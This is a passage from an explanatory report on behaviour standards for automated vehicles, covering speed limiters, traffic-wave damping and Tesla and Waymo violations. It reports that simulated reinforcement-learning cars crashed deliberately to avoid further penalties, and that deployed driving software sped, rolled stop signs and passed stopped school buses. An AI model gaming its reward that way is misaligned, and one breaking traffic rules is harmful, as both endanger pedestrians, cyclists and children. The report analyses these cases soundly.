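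The tracing condition is the more useful part for a regulator. The remote assistant in Austin had the power to answer the car's query about the bus, but meaningful control would also have required a clear enough view of the bus and enough training to answer correctly.

### Speed assistance in New York and London

Intelligent speed assistance gets the local speed limit from a digital map, a camera that reads signs, or both. New York City has installed an active version in 500 of its vehicles, including school buses and refuse trucks. Instead of only warning drivers, the active version stops them from accelerating past a threshold. It doesn't apply the brakes, so a vehicle can still exceed the threshold when coasting downhill.

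Yahoodik and colleagues compared 270 of these vehicles with 270 similar ones without the device, over the 60 days before and the 60 days after it was switched on. They counted only driving within the city at speeds no lower than 5 mph below the limit, because drivers in slow traffic cannot speed. The table shows the share of this time that drivers spent above the threshold, which was 11 mph over the limit for most of the pilot.

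| Roads | With device: before | With device: after | Without device: before | Without device: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.17% | 1.14% | 3.13% | 3.43% |
| 25 mph limit | 0.70% | 0.35% | 0.65% | 0.68% |
| 35 mph limit | 13.56% | 4.86% | 10.21% | 9.49% |
| 50 mph limit | 5.38% | 0.98% | 5.66% | 6.55% |

Severe speeding fell by 64% in the vehicles with the device and rose by about 10% in the others, which is good evidence that the device caused the fall. But the device still allowed drivers to do 31 mph on a 20 mph street, and the time spent at up to 11 mph over the limit didn't change. An automated vehicle that keeps to the limit would drive very differently, so we can't tell from the pilot whether limiters would help human drivers and automated vehicles predict each other. Yahoodik and colleagues suggest a threshold of 20% over the limit, which would allow 24 mph on the same street.

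The city also put the device in vehicles with a history of speeding. Over 30 days, severe speeding in 130 of them fell by 49%. This result is weaker because there was no comparison group. Speeding would probably have fallen in some of these vehicles anyway, since the city chose them for their bad records.

London has limited the speed of about half its buses. On two routes that Transport for London studied, the share of time buses spent speeding in 20 mph zones fell from 14.9% to 1.0% on one and from 17.8% to 3.3% on the other.

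Evidence about crashes is less direct because it comes from forecasts. Yahoodik and colleagues cite a European project that predicted 19% to 28% fewer deaths if speed assistance spread through the market, and 26% to 50% fewer if governments required it. A British study estimated that speed assistance could cut crashes on 70 mph roads by a third. The New York evaluation measured only speeding, so it can't confirm these forecasts.

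The pilot also showed that a limiter can create the differences in speed between vehicles that it is meant to remove. The device sometimes applied the wrong limit where roads ran above or beside one another, and staff had to correct the map by hand. Yahoodik and colleagues recommend exceptions for places such as the Brooklyn Bridge where most traffic goes much faster than the limit. Until most cars have limiters, a human driver with one can have the same trouble matching the surrounding traffic as an automated vehicle that obeys the law.

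Drivers could override the New York device for 15 seconds by pressing a button, for instance to merge onto a highway. Streetsblog New York City's *City Workers Drove Slower in Speed Governor Pilot* (2023) reported that drivers of the first 50 cars had used the override hundreds of times in four months. Even 1,000 overrides would average only five per car per month.

### The EU requirement and US laws for repeat speeders

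The European Union has required intelligent speed assistance in new car models since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024. Manufacturers can choose to warn a speeding driver with a sound, a vibration or pressure from the accelerator pedal, or to control the car's speed automatically. The system must turn back on every time the car starts. However, drivers can override automatic speed control by pressing the accelerator, and manufacturers can meet the requirement with a warning that drivers can ignore.

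Many drivers switch such systems off. Which?, a British consumer organisation, surveyed more than 1,500 drivers about five assistance systems and found that 54% disabled at least one at least some of the time, according to GB News' *Drivers warn of 'terrifying' car features that make steering wheel 'suddenly spin'*. They were most likely to disable speed assistance, usually because they felt they didn't need it. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reported that 59% of more than 500 truck drivers surveyed in Germany didn't use their assistance systems continuously.

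Some of the distrust is reasonable. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* reported that Thatcham Research, which tests vehicles in Britain, found that one model displayed the wrong limit a quarter of the time. If a limiter that nobody could override were wrong as often, the reply to the freedom objection would fail.

US states have instead targeted the worst offenders with active limiters. *A Record-Breaking Year* (2026), by Families for Safe Streets, which campaigns for these laws, lists nine jurisdictions that have passed them. The District of Columbia, Virginia and Washington State were first, and Arizona, Georgia, Hawaii, Illinois, Maryland and New York followed in 2026. Virginia's programme started on 1 July 2026. It covers drivers convicted of reckless driving at more than 100 mph, and offers some other repeat offenders an alternative to losing their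 licence, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

New York's law applies to vehicles with at least 16 speed-camera violations in a year. Families for Safe Streets expects it to affect about 10,000 drivers annually. Washington's law takes effect in January 2029 and will let drivers override the device three times a month, according to the truckers' magazine Land Line. Offenders will have to pay for the installation. That could be a problem for poorer drivers, on whom escalating fines already fall hardest, as IIHS's *Intelligent speed assistance in Washington* (2026) notes.

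The freedom objection is weak against these laws when the alternative is a suspended licence, because a driver with a limiter can still drive. A law requiring limiters for everyone would be harder to pass. Yahoodik and colleagues describe a US survey of 1,802 drivers in which 64% found speed warnings acceptable, but only about half accepted a device that prevents speeding. The state laws may prevent some terrible crashes, but they don't cover the many ordinary drivers who go a little over the limit, and automated vehicles meet those drivers most often.

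## Redesigning roads and traffic control for mixed traffic

Some traffic engineers would judge a vehicle's driving by its effect on everyone else on the road, including drivers too far back to see it, rather than by constraints on the individual vehicle, such as a speed limiter or a minimum following gap. For them, the best following gap is the one that keeps the whole queue moving smoothly, even if human drivers or safety experts would choose a different one. They would also change roads and signals so that automated vehicles can drive in ways that help other traffic.

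### How a small slowdown becomes a jam

On a busy road, one driver brakes slightly, the next reacts late and brakes a little harder, and further back the cars stop. The slowdown travels backwards through the traffic as a stop-and-go wave, with no crash or roadworks to explain it.

If a car slows by 2 metres per second and each driver behind it slows by 10% more than the one ahead, the 20th driver slows by 2 × 1.1²⁰, or about 13.5 m/s, which nearly stops a queue moving at 50 km/h. Replacing one of those 20 drivers with a car that slows by only 30% as much as the one ahead reduces the final drop in speed to 2 × 1.1¹⁹ × 0.3, or about 3.7 m/s.

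This is a simple linear illustration. Real drivers don't all amplify a dip by the same proportion, some change lanes, and no car can have a speed below zero. But it gives a rough idea of how many damping cars a road needs. One damping car offsets about 12 drivers who each amplify a dip by 10%, so one car in 13 would keep waves from growing. If each driver amplified it by 3%, one in 41 would be enough.

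A car can damp a traffic wave by driving at the average speed of the traffic. If the car ahead alternates between 10 m/s and 5 m/s, spending 10 seconds at each, the car behind drives at a steady 7.5 m/s. The gap between them grows by 25 metres while the car ahead is fast and shrinks again while it is slow. That gap might be a fault under a standard that kept cars within the normal range of human driving, as Zhang and colleagues propose.

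### One car on a ring

In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) tested this with 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre circular track. They told the drivers to drive as if in rush-hour traffic and to catch up whenever a gap opened. Stop-and-go waves appeared in all three trials. After at least 45 seconds of waves, one car began to drive at a steadier speed, with a person still steering it.

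In trial A, software held a speed that an observer had chosen. In trial B, a trained human driver did the same by watching the speedometer. In trial C, the software itself calculated the average speed from the car's last 38 seconds of driving.

| Trial | Variation in speed | Fuel used per km | Hard braking | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: software, speed set by an observer | −81% | −43% | −99% | +14% |
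| B: trained human driver | −50% | −22% | −76% | +10% |
| C: software alone | −55% | −28% | −74% | −2.5% |

These figures compare the period when the wave first appeared with the best period under control, so they somewhat overstate the method's benefit. In trial A, the observer tried several speeds. At 7.5 m/s the wave almost disappeared, but at 8 m/s the controlled car was faster than the traffic, had to brake, and started a wave again.

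The gains in traffic flow are doubtful. In trial A, flow was highest, at 2,133 cars per hour, after the software was switched off. In trial C, the track carried 2,160 cars per hour before the wave appeared and only 1,711 during control. The results for fuel and braking are more convincing because both improved in every trial, and in trials A and B they got worse again when control ended.

In trial B, a trained driver in an ordinary car halved the variation in speed. This matters for the choice between standards because governments could teach people to drive this way, which fits Nyholm and Smids's case for changing human drivers as well as automated vehicles. Teaching it would be hard, though, because the driver had practised a lot and someone else was telling him the right speed.

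### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

On a single-lane ring, drivers cannot change lanes to fill a gap. In November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium, led by US universities, tested wave damping on a real motorway by putting 100 cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. There, 276 cameras film a 4.2-mile stretch, and software reconstructs each vehicle's path.

*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* describes the system's two layers. A central planner used live traffic data to choose target speeds and sent them to the cars over the mobile network. Software in each car then adjusted its adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a set gap to the vehicle ahead. Human drivers steered throughout, so the cars had driver assistance rather than automated driving on SAE's scale.

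The training of the software shows how a car can be judged by its effect on others. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, first rewarded a simulated car for saving its own fuel. Some simulated cars crashed because this avoided further penalties, others left huge gaps, and even when the car saved fuel, the traffic as a whole did not. The researchers then included the fuel used by the 24 human-driven cars behind it in the reward. The crashes stopped, and fuel economy rose by 20% for the group and 27% for the car itself. They had also made the software look further ahead in time and given it more information, so the new reward may not explain all of the improvement.

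The final reward function was

reward = 1 − c₁ × (acceleration)² − c₂ × (difference from the planner's target speed)² − c₃ × (average fuel use of the group) − c₄ × (1 if the gap is too short or too long, otherwise 0)

The researchers still had to choose the four weights and the limits on the gap. In the deployed version, the software could switch between the cruise control's three gap settings of roughly 1.2, 1.5 and 2 seconds, all ordinary for human drivers.

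The week didn't go smoothly. On Monday most of the cars ran their standard cruise control, and on Tuesday bad weather kept most of them off the road. The planner's server went offline for about 10 minutes on Wednesday and responded slowly or not at all on Thursday. On Friday all 100 cars ran the new software, and Jang and colleagues list no faults for that day.

The effect of the controlled cars is hard to measure because nobody knows how the traffic would have moved without them. Traffic differs too much from day to day for a simple comparison, and the one day without the fleet had bad weather. Jang and colleagues instead compared vehicles at different distances behind the nearest controlled car. Those close behind varied less in speed and used less fuel, but were slower on average.

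Wave damping should produce that pattern, but the pattern could have another cause. Cars bunch together in congestion, so a vehicle close behind a controlled car is more likely to be in slow traffic anyway. Jang and colleagues call their findings preliminary. The 9% energy saving they report comes from a simulation in which 4% of the cars ran the software.

In another simulation, the version of the software designed for congestion cut average speed by 27.5% when traffic was flowing freely, so the researchers switched to different software above 60 mph. A rule that required every automated vehicle to damp waves would need a similar condition, or it would slow traffic on roads that had no waves.

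### How far the effect reaches

The best evidence from the motorway comes from a single car in the same test. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, followed a Toyota through one wave in the third of four lanes. The variance of speed was 19.6 m²/s² among the vehicles in front of it and 9.4 m²/s² among those up to 400 metres behind, which is 52% lower. The wave continued in the leftmost lane, which had no controlled car.

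The effect faded with distance, and oscillations returned about 600 metres back. When the researchers included all the vehicles up to a kilometre behind, the reduction was only 22%, and at 1.4 kilometres the variance was 5% higher than in front. If each car takes up 25 metres of lane, 600 metres holds 24 cars, so about 4% of the cars in a lane would need to be controlled and evenly spaced. These results come from only one wave, but *Numerical Investigation of Traffic State Reconstruction and Control Using Connected Automated Vehicles* (2020) also found in simulation that performance depended mainly on the average gap between the connected vehicles.

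Controlled cars probably made up less than 4% of traffic in the test. Hayat and colleagues expected 1% to 3%, and *CIRCLES*, the project's report to the US Department of Energy, puts the local share at "upwards of 2%". Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES* page gives about 5% and says the experiment demonstrated that such a share can reduce fuel consumption for all vehicles. That claim goes beyond the published analysis, which found smoother traffic near the controlled cars but had no measure of how much fuel traffic on the whole motorway would have used without them.

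*Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) builds more than 500,000 vehicle trajectories from a longer recording of the same road, covering nine weeks of weekday mornings in 2024. With that much data, researchers could measure how much ordinary mornings differ from one another, then run controlled cars on randomly chosen days.

Drivers behind a damping car get a smoother ride but lose some speed, and the car's own occupants have other drivers moving into the gap ahead of them. Stern and colleagues warn that large gaps may attract lane changes, which can start new waves. The car's owner does save fuel, at least in simulation, which partly makes up for this. Pedestrians and cyclists are little affected because motorways exclude them. On a city street, a long gap might tempt someone to cross, but neither experiment tested that.

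When very few cars are controlled, the benefit shrinks to short stretches behind each one. Some kinds of automation, such as ordinary adaptive cruise control, can make traffic waves worse, according to the project's report. A car could meet every standard for its own following gap and still amplify each dip in speed.

Variable speed limits on overhead signs can work without automated vehicles, as long as drivers obey them. Stern and colleagues cite a possible 5% gain in capacity, but the signs are expensive and affect traffic only where they are installed. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) describes a system on Interstate 24 that uses machine learning to set the limits.

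### A white light at junctions

Road users' paths conflict mostly at junctions, which mixed traffic will use for a long time. Tzortzoglou (2025), in *Safe and Efficient Coexistence of Autonomous Vehicles with Human-Driven Traffic*, cites an estimate that vehicles will not all be connected and automated before 2060.

In 2020 Niroumand, Tajalli and colleagues proposed adding a "white phase" to traffic lights. When enough of the approaching vehicles are automated, the light turns white to signal that human drivers should follow the car in front and stop when it stops. The automated vehicles communicate by radio to arrange which group crosses first, and each leads the human drivers behind it. When too few vehicles are automated, the signal returns to green, amber and red.

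The white phase changes what counts as good driving. At an ordinary light, an automated vehicle is responsible for its own crossing. During a white phase, it also has to allow for the drivers behind it, who rely on it to judge whether they have time to cross. If one of them hesitates and the group splits, that driver may enter the junction just as the next group sets off.

The share of automated vehicles it needs depends on how strict the switching rule is. Suppose automated vehicles arrive in random order at a junction with four single-lane approaches, and human drivers need an automated vehicle in front of them to follow.

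| Share of vehicles that are automated | Average number of human drivers ahead of the first automated vehicle | Chance that automated vehicles are at the front of all four queues |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 0.01% |
| 30% | 2.3 | 0.8% |
| 50% | 1 | 6% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 66% |

If the light could turn white only when an automated vehicle headed every queue, it would hardly ever do so until almost all vehicles were automated. A more flexible controller could use an ordinary green to clear the human drivers at the front and then turn white. If 10% of vehicles are automated, an average of nine cars must clear first, and the green may end before they do. At 30%, only two or three must clear, which is more practical.

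A simpler design leaves the traffic lights unchanged. *Mixed platoon control of automated and human-driven vehicles at a signalized intersection* (2020) treats one automated vehicle and the human drivers behind it as a group. The automated vehicle adjusts its speed as it approaches the intersection so that the whole group uses less fuel and gets through more efficiently. The human drivers would only have to follow the car ahead, as they do now. In simulations with several different shares of automated vehicles, this design did better than planning for the automated vehicle alone.

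A white phase could easily make pedestrians worse off. It lets groups of vehicles cross in quick succession from different directions, but somebody on foot needs several seconds with no vehicles on the crossing. Each walk signal interrupts the flow, so an engineer who measured only vehicle delay would have a reason to make pedestrians wait longer. A cyclist at the front of a queue may have no vehicle to follow and no radio. If the system is meant to assess driving by its effect on traffic as a whole, it should also count delays to pedestrians and cyclists.

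### Lanes for automated vehicles only

In a lane reserved for automated vehicles, cars could follow at gaps that would be reckless in mixed traffic. At 30 metres per second, with cars 5 metres long, a lane carries about 2,270 cars an hour if drivers keep the average Michigan highway headway of 1.42 seconds, and about 4,700 if the headway is 0.6 seconds. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety allows the shorter headway if each car responds within half a second and can brake as hard as the one ahead, at 8 m/s². A road authority could require both capabilities for entry to the lane.

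Reserving a lane for automated vehicles leaves fewer lanes for human drivers. Suppose that a four-lane carriageway is full, at about 9,080 cars an hour, and 5% of them are automated. If the authority reserves one lane, the other 95% of drivers, about 8,620 an hour, have to fit into three lanes that carry 6,810. The queue then grows by about 1,810 cars an hour beside a mostly empty lane. Until a quarter of the cars are automated, people who can't afford an automated vehicle lose time for the benefit of those who can.

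Reserving a lane for automated vehicles early on may also be unnecessary. *Traffic Flow Characteristics and Lane Use Strategies for Connected and Automated Vehicle* (2019) cites research in which connected automated vehicles improved traffic even when they were few and had no dedicated lane. Most of this evidence comes from simulations, because field tests have been too small to show effects on a whole traffic stream. *Shared-phase-dedicated-lane based intersection control with mixed traffic of human-driven vehicles* (2021) studies a compromise for junctions, in which automated vehicles have their own lane but share a signal phase with human drivers.

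On city streets, the space might come from a cycle lane, a bus lane or the pavement. If the city widens the road instead, an extra 3.5-metre lane adds about 3 seconds to a pedestrian's crossing time at 1.2 metres per second. Slower walkers would spend longer in the road, next to the lane with the shortest gaps between vehicles.

### China's vehicle-road-cloud pilots

China is trying a more expensive change that leaves the lanes open to everyone. In July 2024 the government chose 20 cities, including Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen, to pilot "vehicle-road-cloud integration", according to Caixin's *‘Vehicle-Road-Cloud Integration’ Pilot Program to Include 20 Cities* (2024). Yicai describes the idea as linking smart cars with roadside sensors and cloud-based control systems, so that a car doesn't have to rely on what it can detect by itself.

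At a junction where a hedge hides the cross street, a camera on a pole can detect whether the road is clear and signal this to an approaching car, so the car doesn't have to edge over the line to look. A behaviour standard could allow connected cars to drive differently from other cars there, but it would also have to specify what they do when the connection fails. The server trouble on Interstate 24 suggests that such failures will happen. Hayat and colleagues gave their car a fallback mode for this, in which it set its speed using only its own sensors.

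By 2026, the pilots had grown to include more than 60,000 roadside and other smart devices across the 20 cities, according to a July report by Internet Info Agency (2026). Nationally, China had opened over 57,000 kilometres of roads for testing and demonstrations. China Daily reports that in Ordos, one of the cities building such a system, companies may test on every public road and 300 automated trucks are driving in platoons as a demonstration.

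Common technical rules have taken longer. The government had aimed for a unified framework of standards by 2026. In January, Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that a standard for grading roadside equipment on city streets was still a draft for public comment and was expected to be released in the first half of the year. It listed ten functions as ready for wide use, such as sending traffic-signal information to cars and coordinating emergency braking.

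Money is the bigger difficulty. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2024) reported that Beijing's project will cost 9.94 billion yuan and cover 6,050 junctions. That is about 1.6 million yuan per junction. Li Keqiang, a member of the academy (not the former premier), said that many cities had struggled to find a commercial model despite heavy investment. Caixin (2024) described carmakers as reluctant to take part. All About Industries' *China* (2025) explains that carmakers can't charge customers for the technology, and that the government is experimenting with special bonds to pay for it.

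The public, including people who don't drive, pays first for junctions that send data to cars, because carmakers have little reason to add the technology until many junctions have it. Equipping a junction costs the same whether 2% of passing cars can use its data or all of them can. Pedestrians and cyclists would be on camera at every equipped junction. They could benefit early if a camera spots someone stepping out from behind a van, but only when the approaching car is connected.

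Some of the same equipment can help before many cars are connected. Tzortzoglou cites evidence that signals that adjust their timing to current traffic shorten journeys and reduce stops. These signals benefit every vehicle at the junction, and a city could also program them to count people waiting to cross.

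## Is ordinary human driving good enough to copy?

Most junctions won't get roadside cameras or white lights for years, so automated vehicles will have to cross them among people who drive as they do now. Nearly all ordinary driving ends without a crash, so those who would base the standard on recordings of it consider it a reasonable model, but a lot of it is also illegal.

### Speeding, rolling stops and short gaps

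Speeding is the best-measured common traffic violation. In British government figures for 2023, about 45% of cars on motorways and 44% on 30 mph roads were over the limit when traffic was flowing freely. Kloeden and colleagues (1997) compared cars that had crashed in Adelaide with other cars passing the same places. In 60 km/h zones, the risk of a crash causing injury roughly doubled with every 5 km/h above the limit.

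Part of the reason is physics. Suppose two drivers see an obstacle at the same moment, take one second to respond and brake at 7 m/s². The driver travelling at 50 km/h stops after about 28 metres. The driver travelling at 60 km/h is still moving at 40 km/h after the same distance.

The effect of incomplete stops is less clear. The study that counted them from video didn't link them to crashes. Retting and colleagues (2003) looked at police reports on crashes at stop signs in four US cities and found that about 70% involved a violation of the sign. Those violations include failing to yield, and in many of these crashes the driver had stopped, then pulled out into someone's path. Looking properly may matter more than stopping completely, although a driver who stops has more time to look.

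For following distance, the risk depends on how quickly the driver responds. If both cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the follower avoids a crash only by responding within the time headway. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with braking at 7 m/s², a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond would hit the car in front at these closing speeds:

| Time headway | Closing speed at impact |
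|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 10.5 m/s (38 km/h) |
| 1.42 s, the Michigan highway average | 5.8 m/s (21 km/h) |
| 2 s | No crash |

So even the average highway gap in Michigan is slightly too short for this driver. It usually does no harm because the car in front rarely brakes that hard.

The popularity of a habit is weak evidence that it is safe, because serious crashes are rare for any one driver. At the human benchmark of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, somebody who drives 13,000 miles a year would have one about every 370 years. Drivers can follow too closely all their lives and never learn that it was a mistake. A fleet drives enough miles for the risk to show much sooner. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), and at the human rate they would have had a serious crash every two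 or three weeks.

### Software that speeds on purpose

For much of 2026, European governments argued about whether software may exceed the speed limit because human drivers do. The dispute concerned Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which is driver assistance, not automated driving, so a person must watch the road and remains responsible. Its "speed offset" let the driver choose how far the car could exceed the limit, up to 50%.

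Sweden's transport authority opposed EU approval unless Tesla removed the feature that lets its system exceed speed limits. It argued that letting automated systems speed systematically could weaken the law and the safety gains that automation promises, according to a Reuters report relayed in *自动驾驶可以超速？* (周, 2026).

 

The objection to speeding is stronger for software than for people. A driver who speeds decides for one car on one trip and can be fined, whereas a company that programs its cars to speed decides for every car it sells. The pedestrians who bear the risk get none of the saved time. Nyholm and Smids's principle that nobody should adapt to illegal habits also counts against programming cars to speed.

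Germany's transport ministry was willing to accept a smaller excess and agreed with Tesla on a cap of 10% over the limit, reasoning that small excesses can sometimes smooth traffic flow, according to Nedelea in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the lower cap in November, according to Afonso (2026) in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. The offset also returns to zero each time the car starts, according to IT之家's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), so a driver who wants to speed has to choose to do so on every trip.

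The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) had asked governments to reject the offset altogether, arguing in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) that it was unlawful. EU member states may vote on approval on 15 December 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

Germany's argument works best on motorways, where matching the surrounding traffic has some value and there are no pedestrians. It works badly in towns, because driving ten per cent over a 60 km/h limit, at 66 km/h, would more than double the risk of an injury crash according to the Adelaide figures. Those figures describe human drivers, and a computer that responds faster would reduce the risk somewhat, but it can't shorten the braking distance.

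### When breaking a rule is safer

Some traffic violations protect people outside the car. Suppose a cyclist's handlebars reach 0.8 metres into a 3.5-metre lane. A car 1.8 metres wide that leaves 1.5 metres of room will extend 4.1 metres from the near edge of the lane, crossing the far line by 0.6 metres. If that line is solid, the car can obey it by passing closer to the cyclist, which is the worst option. It can also wait behind the cyclist, which is legal and safe but may take a long time and tempt drivers further back to overtake both of them.

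Giving a cyclist room is a good reason to cross a lane line. It would be just as good a reason if no human driver did so, which means it doesn't support copying people. Rolling through a stop sign is different because the occupants save time while other people bear any extra risk.

Lawmakers can also write the exception into the rules. Britain's Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid white line, if the road is clear, to overtake a cyclist travelling at 10 mph or less. A car that follows this rule breaks no law, and its engineers don't have to guess how often people would cross. But software may learn to overtake cyclists without learning when it is allowed to. In October 2026, a Belgian test found Tesla's FSD trying to pass cyclists illegally (Carscoops, *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally*, 2026).

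### Tesla's rolling stop

In October 2020, Tesla gave some drivers a test version of FSD that could roll through stop signs, probably the clearest case of a company deliberately programming a common human violation. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists the conditions. The driver had to have the function enabled, and the junction had to be an all-way stop, where traffic from every direction must stop. Every road entering it needed a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The car had to be travelling below 5.6 mph in good visibility, with no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists detected nearby. If any condition failed, the car stopped completely.

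Those conditions are stricter than those many people apply. As the earlier stop-sign calculation showed, a system that learned from drivers who mostly roll through stop signs would roll every time, whereas Tesla's engineers had at least decided when rolling was acceptable. Insurance Journal reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defended the function on Twitter, writing "there were no safety issues".

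NHTSA disagreed, and after two meetings with the agency in January 2022, Tesla agreed to recall 53,822 cars and disabled the function with a software update. The recall was formally voluntary, so NHTSA never had to prove in court that the function was dangerous. The recall filing describes the risk as a possible increase in collisions, and Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

The absence of crashes doesn't prove Musk right either, because only a limited group of drivers used the function and nobody published how often their cars rolled through stop signs. The function's safety also depended on how well the car detected people. At 5.6 mph a car travels 2.5 metres every second, so if it detects a pedestrian one second late, it may already be on the crossing. A full stop gives the cameras and the human supervisor another chance to see a pedestrian they missed.

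### "Assertive" and "Mad Max"

Tesla's Assertive driving style made rolling stops, followed other cars more closely and changed lanes more often, according to CarExpert. Selectable styles like this let the customer decide how much risk other people face.

A year later Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with the test software. Fortune (2023) reported that the cars could misbehave at junctions, for instance by going straight on from a turn-only lane, and didn't always follow speed limits.

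In October 2025 NHTSA asked Tesla for information about a faster driver assistance mode called Mad Max. Some drivers had reported on social media that it could exceed speed limits. *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode* (Shepardson, 2025) quotes a post that Tesla had shared to promote the mode: "If you are running late, this is the mode for you." NHTSA said publicly that the human behind the wheel is fully responsible for obeying traffic law.

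That request is separate from a larger investigation that NHTSA had opened the same month, covering about 2.9 million Teslas. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) cites 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most of the reports concern cars that ran red lights or entered lanes for oncoming traffic. These look more like errors than copied habits, since few people would defend either as normal driving. In December the agency sent Tesla a long list of questions about traffic signals, lane use, wrong-way driving and railway crossings, but none about Mad Max or any other speed setting (NHTSA, *Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025). NHTSA (2026) later gave Tesla until 13 April 2026 to answer one question, about software changes.

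Tesla's robotaxis raise the issue more directly, because they have an automated driving system and no supervising driver to blame. A petition filed in September 2026 alleges that they exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates the fleet at 1,000 vehicles and reports four incidents and no crashes. The agency has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate, according to *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026).

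### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's cars have passed stopped school buses, as human drivers also do, but no investigator has found that the cars learned this from people.

The first federal investigation followed an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A Waymo car came out of a side street towards the right side of a stopped bus and halted. It then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued down the road past the extended stop arm. NHTSA thought similar earlier incidents were likely, given how many miles the fleet was driving.

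More cases soon emerged. Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools recorded six, according to Claims Journal. In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as a letter about the Austin incidents had requested. By January 2026 the Austin count had reached 20, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026).

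Waymo finished installing its software fix on 17 November 2025. Its safety board met on 2 December and reviewed, among other things, how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Waymo told NHTSA in its filing that the board decided on a recall anyway. The company therefore did not treat the human rate, whatever it was, as a sufficient defence.

Waymo's own explanation in that filing, a feature for keeping out of the way of buses combined with a new prediction method, covers only the incidents before the fix. For the Austin incident of 12 January 2026, the NTSB has established the sequence of events, including the remote assistant's wrong answer, but hasn't determined the probable cause. NHTSA hasn't explained why most of the incidents it identified came after the fix. Its November 2026 query, which covers 2,895 vehicles, is meant to find out. Waymo reports no citations since March,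 according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

### How strong is Waymo's crash record?

The same cars have a far better crash record than people, but the comparison of serious crashes relies on very few Waymo crashes. Waymo's rate is rounded, so the actual number could be from two to four, against about 57 for human drivers. With three crashes, a 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from 0.6 to 8.8, which puts Waymo's rate 85% to 99% below the human one. With four, the lower end of that range is still 82%. This calculation treats the human benchmark as exact, which it isn't, but the benchmark would have to be far too high to account for the difference.

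Less severe crashes are common enough to compare by type. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025) did this for 56.7 million miles driven by the company's automated vehicles up to January 2025. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96% less frequent than for human drivers (confidence interval 87% to 99%). Injury crashes with pedestrians were 92% less frequent, and those with cyclists 82%. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more frequent.

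Some critics think that average drivers are too low a standard. The average includes people who are drunk, asleep or texting, and about 30% of US traffic deaths involve a driver over the legal alcohol limit. Nobody would hire a taxi driver just for being safer than that average. The usual reply is that these drivers are on the road now, so replacing them with safer automated vehicles helps people even if an excellent driver would be safer still. On this view, a regulator who waits for excellence accepts more deaths in the meantime.

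Waymo researchers tested the higher standard by reconstructing fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulating them with a different driver in the car that had to respond to the danger (Scanlon and colleagues, 2022). A model driver who was sober and always watching the road avoided 62.5% of the crashes and cut the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's system avoided 75% and cut the risk by 93%. The exact difference between the two means little, because the company was testing its own product in a small set of simulated crashes. The model driver's 84% reduction is more interesting because it suggests that most of the benefit comes from paying attention.

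The choice of benchmark probably doesn't change the conclusion about Waymo's crash record. It matters more for a new company whose cars are only 20% safer than the average driver, because those cars might still be more dangerous than a sober driver.

### Good results from bad habits

A lower crash rate doesn't show which driving habits produced it. Waymo's cars don't get drunk or tired, can look in every direction at once, and may also stop more fully or leave longer gaps than human drivers do. Any of these differences could account for fewer crashes at junctions.

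An automated vehicle could have a harmful habit and still have an excellent safety record. Suppose constant attention prevents 90% of serious crashes, reducing the human rate from 0.21 to 0.021 per million miles. If the vehicle also copies a human following gap that doubles the remaining risk, its rate is 0.042. That is 80% below the human rate, but a safer gap would prevent half of its serious crashes. Someone who looked only at the overall crash rate might conclude that the human gap was fine.

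A company could separate the effects by experiment, assigning two versions of its software to trips at random. The versions would be identical except that one leaves a longer gap or makes a fuller stop. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one version doubles the rate of serious crashes, the company would need about 65 such crashes across both versions. Reaching that number would take more than 4 billion miles if the safer version matched Waymo's present rate.

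Near misses are quicker to count. If one version produced a dangerously short post-encroachment time once in every 1,000 stops and the other did so twice, about 43,000 stops would be enough to detect the difference. Researchers would first have to show that these near misses predict crashes for automated vehicles, since an automated vehicle may safely handle a gap that would frighten a human driver. They would also need to take the same measurements for human drivers at the same junctions and record whether each driver was paying attention. That would show whether rolling through a stop sign is dangerous in itself or mainly when the driver isn't looking.

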